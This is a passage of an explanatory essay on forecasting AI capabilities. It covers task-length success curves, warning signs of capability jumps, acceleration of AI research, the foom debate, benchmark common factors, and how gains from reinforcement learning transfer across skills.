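Most of these examples are small tasks chosen because something odd happened. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked whether AI's progress on ordinary work looks sudden or gradual. The researchers, from MIT, started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and kept the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They then:

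1. had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples of each task, with all the necessary information in the prompt;
2. collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025;
3. asked people with at least six months' experience in the occupation to confirm that an example was realistic, estimate how long it would take a person, and rate five models' answers from 1 to 9.

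The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The raters did not know that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

Success hardly depended on how long the task would take a person. The fitted curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t))

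where t is the human time in minutes. It gives a success rate of 68% for ten-minute tasks, 62% for 100-minute tasks and 55% for 1,000-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in length therefore costs about 6.6 percentage points.

The slope matters because it determines how suddenly models become able to do a task. On a graph of success rate against task length, where each step to the right means tasks ten times longer, a steep curve means that models nearly always succeed at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones. When models improve, the curve moves right, and the tasks it passes go from almost certain failure to almost certain success, like a crashing wave. If the slope is gentle, the same movement raises the success rate slightly at every length, like a rising tide.

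The table shows what happens to a task that ends up at 60% success when models improve enough to do equally well on tasks ten times longer.

| Curve | Slope per tenfold increase in length | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's text tasks | −0.27 | 53% | 60% |
| METR's software tasks | −1.08 | 34% | 60% |
| A true cliff, for comparison | −5 | 1% | 60% |

METR's curve is four times as steep as MIT's but still far from a sudden jump. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a task on METR's curve takes about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% success. On MIT's curve, the same rise would take nearly eight years at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured.

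They measured that pace from the best models of each period. On tasks that take an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and it rose by similar amounts on shorter and longer tasks. If the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. The researchers consider that an upper bound because they expect growth in compute to slow.

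The same data also give a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's. The faster doubling follows mostly from the flat curve. When success barely falls with task length, a small rise in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Mertens and colleagues make this point and prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

### Why software tasks give a steeper curve

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why MIT's curve is flatter than METR's and ruled most of them out. METR's set includes tasks that take seconds, which models almost always complete, but removing the shortest tasks only changed the slope of METR's curve from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten MIT's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Pooling results from different models could also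 flatten it, but the curves for individual models were mostly just as flat.

They think the nature of the tasks is a more likely cause. One bug can ruin a whole program, whereas one weak paragraph doesn't make the rest of a report useless. In their model, the slope is steeper when the number of steps that must all go right grows faster with task length.

That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Among the jobs MIT grouped as "computer and mathematical", the slope was −0.29, almost the same as the average. If software work inherently produced a steep slope, the slope for these jobs should have been closer to METR's. The difference may come less from the subject than from how each study set and scored its tasks.

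MIT's format probably makes long tasks too easy. Much of a week-long job is finding information, opening files, trying things and talking to people. An example that supplies all the facts and asks for at most 700 words leaves out most of that work. Mertens and colleagues note that 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words, so the limit rarely cut answers short. But the models had been given the limit and would have aimed for short answers from the start.

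Human ratings can also flatten a curve. Suppose the true success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, and raters misjudge a quarter of the answers at random. The measured rate would fall only from 70% to 30%. Raters are especially likely to misjudge answers on long tasks because checking a week's analysis properly can take hours, a difficulty that automated tests like METR's don't have.

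The study's advice to governments goes slightly beyond its evidence. It concludes that individual workers are less likely to be blindsided because AI is improving gradually at all kinds of tasks. But a gradual average can hide sudden changes in particular tasks, as it did in METR's data. If a random tenth of all tasks switched from certain failure to certain success each year, the average would rise by ten percentage points a year for tasks of every length, and the people who did those tasks would still be surprised. Only five of the 41 models attempted each example, too few to follow individual tasks closely. The study does establish that AI is improving at long text tasks along with short ones, rather than reaching the long ones only at the end.

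### Seeing a jump in advance

Developers can predict a model's loss before they train it. Wei notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Specific abilities have been much harder to predict, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) set out to explain why. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of loss over time and called loss an excellent research tool. But even a perfect forecast of loss would now cover only part of a model's training, because loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

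Researchers can get earlier warning of an ability by giving small models extra training on a task and seeing how soon they learn it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that used this method to anticipate an ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for leading models has recently grown about fivefold a year, so predicting across a fourfold increase gives roughly ten months' warning.

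Another approach is to look inside the model for the parts of a skill. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points. The head that links each token to the one before it, the same kind that Baherwani and colleagues found, formed first. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks would learn to continue repeated patterns (rank correlation 0.98). The warning typically came about 15% of a training run in advance, which would be about two weeks in a 100-day run.

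Howe also tested the method on an artificial language in which the first head was useful for something else, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the full skill. A stricter rule, which required the parts to be working together, gave none. This is an impressive result for a well-understood skill in a small network, but nobody has a list of the parts that make up hacking skill.

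Without such a list, forecasters mostly extend trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that forecasters can keep tracking progress after models reach the maximum score on any one of them. It projected that by October 2028 the best models would improve by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and warned that the trend might already have changed. Forecasters cannot predict a break in a trend by extending it, and they need time to recognise a break after it happens.

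*TasteVal* (2026) compares models' choice of experiments with that of human experts. It searched for the date at which two straight lines fitted the results much better than one, and found a clear break with GPT-5.2, in December 2025, on a measure called the compute multiplier. A second measure from the same study peaked at the same date but showed no statistically significant break, so the choice of measure still affects whether progress looks sudden. The test also needs at least three models on each side of a break, so nobody could have used it to identify this one until more models had followed GPT-5.2.

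Progress can also return to its earlier trend after a jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which went well beyond AISI's trend in hacking, was also far above Anthropic's trend on a general index of capabilities. But *Over eight months of progress in two* includes a statement from Anthropic that its next public model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend line. At the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, that is a lead of less than a month. The two models may have differed in size or purpose, so this is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was an isolated case.

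Forecasts of progress in language models have a mixed record. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on two difficult benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Progress was much faster than the professional forecasters expected, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts had underestimated it even more. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. But according to CSET, the predictions that forecasters made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

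In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire particular capabilities, and that experts disagree about how much the newer methods will help. That still seems right, since Howe's results concern tiny networks and *TasteVal* found its break after it had happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that the field has no resolved long-range forecasts to judge its methods by. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which was mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, recommends frequent monitoring to catch breaks in trend and identifies the automation of AI research as the most important thing to watch. If AI speeds up the research that produces it, many separate trends could steepen at once.

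There are signs that this has begun. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which progress is proportional to

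(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, whether from people or AI, if compute stays fixed. If compute also doubles, it takes only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their ideas, so the extra chips would account for part of the faster progress. If so, AI research is less likely to accelerate without warning, because a company has to order and install chips before using them.

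## How far a gain in one skill spreads to others

Faster AI research would bring more dangers at once if each advance improved many skills instead of one. People were already arguing about this in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger than its predecessor without using centuries of human Go knowledge. It also had a simpler design and came from a single lab. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing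 them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Software that does something broad usually combines many such tools in complicated ways, so another good tool gave little evidence about whether a few of them could ever do most of the work in an economy. He thought progress, averaged over all kinds of work, had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries. He considered the complexity of broad, capable systems the best evidence on the question, and in 2017 the main example of such a system was the human brain.

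The evidence at the time better supported Hanson's side of the argument about Go. AlphaZero soon showed that the method worked for other board games, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each one.

### One network for many tasks

A language model is different because it uses one network for every task. The same parameters help it predict the next word of a proof, a legal brief and a recipe, and many of them support abilities that all three require, such as keeping track of what an earlier sentence referred to. Improving a shared ability can help wherever the model uses it, so a better base model (the network after it has learned to predict text but before further training) can improve many skills together.

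Language models have mostly supported Yudkowsky's view on design. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models that simply predicted web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Hanson's test of complexity can now be applied to broad, capable systems, and their basic design is fairly simple. His estimate of centuries looks far too long. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that large, "lumpy" innovations could change his view, and learning from text at this scale is a good candidate.

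But the complexity Hanson expected still exists in the billions of numbers that make up a language model. Language models learned most of these numbers from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries. By late 2025, no lab had pulled far ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the ten best models, which came from several companies, within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the best score rose by 0.55 units a year, a gap of four or five months.

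### Estimating a common factor

If skills rise together, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

This agreement lets researchers sum up a model's ability in a single number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

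1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer adjusts all these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The table shows the predicted scores on two benchmarks when a is 2.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
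|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

Suppose one model was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 88%, while another was tested only on the hard one and scored 50%. The method can still put the second model a full unit ahead if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder one is than the other. These overlaps are essential because the researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

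The resulting index accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the median single benchmark accounted for 62%. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index did not use METR's tasks when it was launched, so the researchers had not built this match into it.

Much of the agreement, however, could come from the passage of time. METR's measurements run from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Even two unrelated skills would correlate strongly if developers worked on both every year.

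Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, all skills depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the contingent world, developers have to invest in each skill separately, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the skills.

Epoch looked for other factors with principal component analysis. This method chooses a weight for each benchmark so that the models' weighted total scores capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then repeats the process on the remaining variation. The first total captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models.

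The second total was only borderline significant, but a colleague of the analyst recognised it at once as "Claude". Anthropic's models were strong at acting as agents and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so Epoch took this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. The weakness in mathematics did not last, and Mowshowitz reports that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That fits either world, since Anthropic could have improved a general ability or worked on mathematics directly.

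A more serious objection is that the common factor describes only the skills people choose to test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. *General capability* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests partly depend on the models being measured. If a program can mark nearly all the tests, and developers train models on problems of that kind, the common factor may result from the shared training method.

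The MIT study of ordinary text tasks partly answers this objection, because people graded those answers and models still improved across the tasks. A stronger test would use an unusual skill that models had not been trained in. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Epoch's own EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test learning from experience, is close to such a test. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled with it. Newer models may do better, but at that point models that scored well on other tests were still weak at this one.

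### The same pace from different starting points

Two skills can improve at the same rate while one stays years behind the other. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including some with tasks unlike its own. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its software tasks, so the individual estimates are rough.

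| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

METR could not give a useful time horizon for video because questions about longer videos were barely harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

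Closing a fiftyfold gap takes between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would reach programming's 2025 level in just under two years. At the rate Tesla's driving system has improved, closing a gap of that size would take more than nine years. A forecaster therefore needs to know a skill's own rate of progress, and the rate for programming may be a poor substitute.

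A lag can also have a specific cause. On one benchmark for operating a computer, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its developers examined. A single fix might close much of such a gap. But models also had short horizons on a second benchmark that gave them the structure of each web page, so clicking was probably not the only problem.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence of a common pace across fields than it seems, because benchmarks are easy to score and therefore to train on, as METR acknowledges. Researchers may also write benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. The benchmarks test hardly any of the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders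 of magnitude.

Models of similar overall strength also differ in particular skills. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a set of real programming problems than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based test. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures such differences by recalculating a model's capability using only benchmarks from one field. These scores cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

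### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers can test whether training one skill improves another by, for example, training a model on mathematics alone and then testing it on other tasks. Correlations between skills cannot show this. The most important case for forecasting is whether reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically also improves skills that cannot be checked that way.

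In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation, reproducing a larger model's correct solutions. The other learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before, % | After imitation, % | After reinforcement, % |
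|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged several other skills and reinforcement did not. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement changes the model less. On mathematics problems, reinforcement shifted the model's internal activity less than half as far as imitation did. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern within mathematics, where scores on other tests rose after reinforcement but not after imitation.

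The results in the table are encouraging, but they do not settle the question about checkers, because a program can mark all these tests against set answers or rules. Gains outside mathematics and science were uneven, and instruction following barely improved. Part of the jump in conversational questions probably came from giving answers in the expected form, since a model of this size that gets only 10% right may already know many of the answers.

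Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

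Outside their training fields, the 18 models behind these averages ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six improved. Eight of the 18 scored worse even in the fields they had trained on, so they had no gain that could spread to other fields.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training a small model on 40,000 problems from a single field. The effect on other fields depended on the starting model. Training on mathematics raised one model's mathematics score by 3.1 points but lowered its score in other fields by 1.8. With a different starting model, mathematics rose by 6.5 points and other fields by 1.4, a small but statistically significant gain.

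Differences between the starting models may also explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Huan and colleagues started with a base model that had not yet learned to use its abilities well, while Hu and colleagues started with one that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. In the first round of reinforcement learning, a model may learn habits that help almost everywhere, such as working through a problem and giving a clear answer, and in later rounds it may gain skill at particular kinds of problem. In line with this, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics grew as training continued, then levelled off.

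### When no program can mark the answer

Unlike the previous two studies, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills without a checker. The researchers varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 open-ended conversation prompts. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often another language model judged the trained model's conversational answers to be better than a reference model's.

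| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500), % | Programming (HumanEval), % | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2), % | Conversation (Arena-Hard), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked mathematics also improved conversation substantially. It produced 45% of the gain from direct conversation training on one test and 71% on the other. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 43% and 59%.

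But the gain seems to have a ceiling. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored almost the same in conversation as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on conversation itself took far fewer examples, with 1,000 prompts, scored by the reward model, producing results at least as good on AlpacaEval 2.

Training on conversation improved mathematics more than the reverse. The conversation-trained model had no correct answers to check against during training, yet it almost matched the mathematics-trained model on MATH500 and in programming. On harder competition problems, it scored 11.7% against 14.3%. Most of the mathematical gain at this scale must have come from drawing out abilities the base model already had, which almost any sensible reinforcement learning could do. This fits the idea that early gains are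 broad and later ones narrow.

A model judged the conversations, with no human judges, and a reward model may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, conversation training still beat training on checked mathematics on Arena-Hard, but its lead fell from 15 points to 8. They did not test long tasks or models that reason at length before answering.

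Gains can spread unevenly even among skills that a program can check. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra and geometry. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on any of four fields improved mathematics, and training on some of them improved science, but logic and puzzles mostly improved only when trained directly. Mathematics may be unusually easy to improve by training on other skills, so gains there are not a reliable sign of gains elsewhere.

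Researchers are also building separate training methods for open-ended work, which they would hardly need if training on mathematics improved that work enough. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had a language model compare pieces of writing using criteria that changed during training, which makes the criteria harder for the model being trained to exploit. People preferred the resulting model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as writing and summarising into a game in which players try to identify a hidden "spy" from each player's work. The program has a record of the spy's identity, so it can check every guess exactly. It cannot check whether the writing is good, so the method works only as far as winning the game requires good writing.

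All these experiments used small models, and leading companies train on far more varied problems. Results from the leading models also suggest that transfer is partial. METR saw clear progress on one of its judgement tasks within a year, but scores on TASTE stayed near chance while mathematics scores rose sharply. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the progress on judgement came from training on mathematics rather than from direct training on judgement.

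### Warning signs for dangerous skills

Improvements to a base model can improve its hacking, biological knowledge and persuasion together. Claude Mythos Preview was far above the earlier trend in hacking and on a general index of capabilities. An evaluator who finds a jump in one dangerous skill therefore has good reason to test the others immediately.

The size of the jump is a poor guide to the results of those tests. Suppose that scores for two skills follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7 across models, about what Epoch found for benchmarks in different categories. If a model is two standard deviations above average at one skill, the best guess for the other is 1.4 standard deviations above average. But the 95% range runs from 0 to 2.8, so the model could be average at the second skill or even further above average than at the first. Among models released at about the same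 time, the correlation is probably lower, which would make the guess less accurate.

Skills that improve together can still reach dangerous levels at different times. If two skills both double at METR's typical pace but one starts fifty times lower, it will cross the same threshold almost two years after the other. Some obstacles are outside the model, such as the days that cells take to grow.

Narrow training is harder to detect with general measures. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a hacking index. A developer could train a model intensively to break into networks and see little change in its general score. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may score low on the general index even if they are very capable in their own field. A biological design program could be dangerous without being able to hold a conversation,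 and a general index would not show that danger.

General measures are more useful for noticing that overall progress has sped up. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but their method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. On real data, it showed the pace nearly doubling around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, an increase just below the threshold for an alarm. An alarm would give evaluators a reason to test more often, but they would still need a separate test for each dangerous skill.
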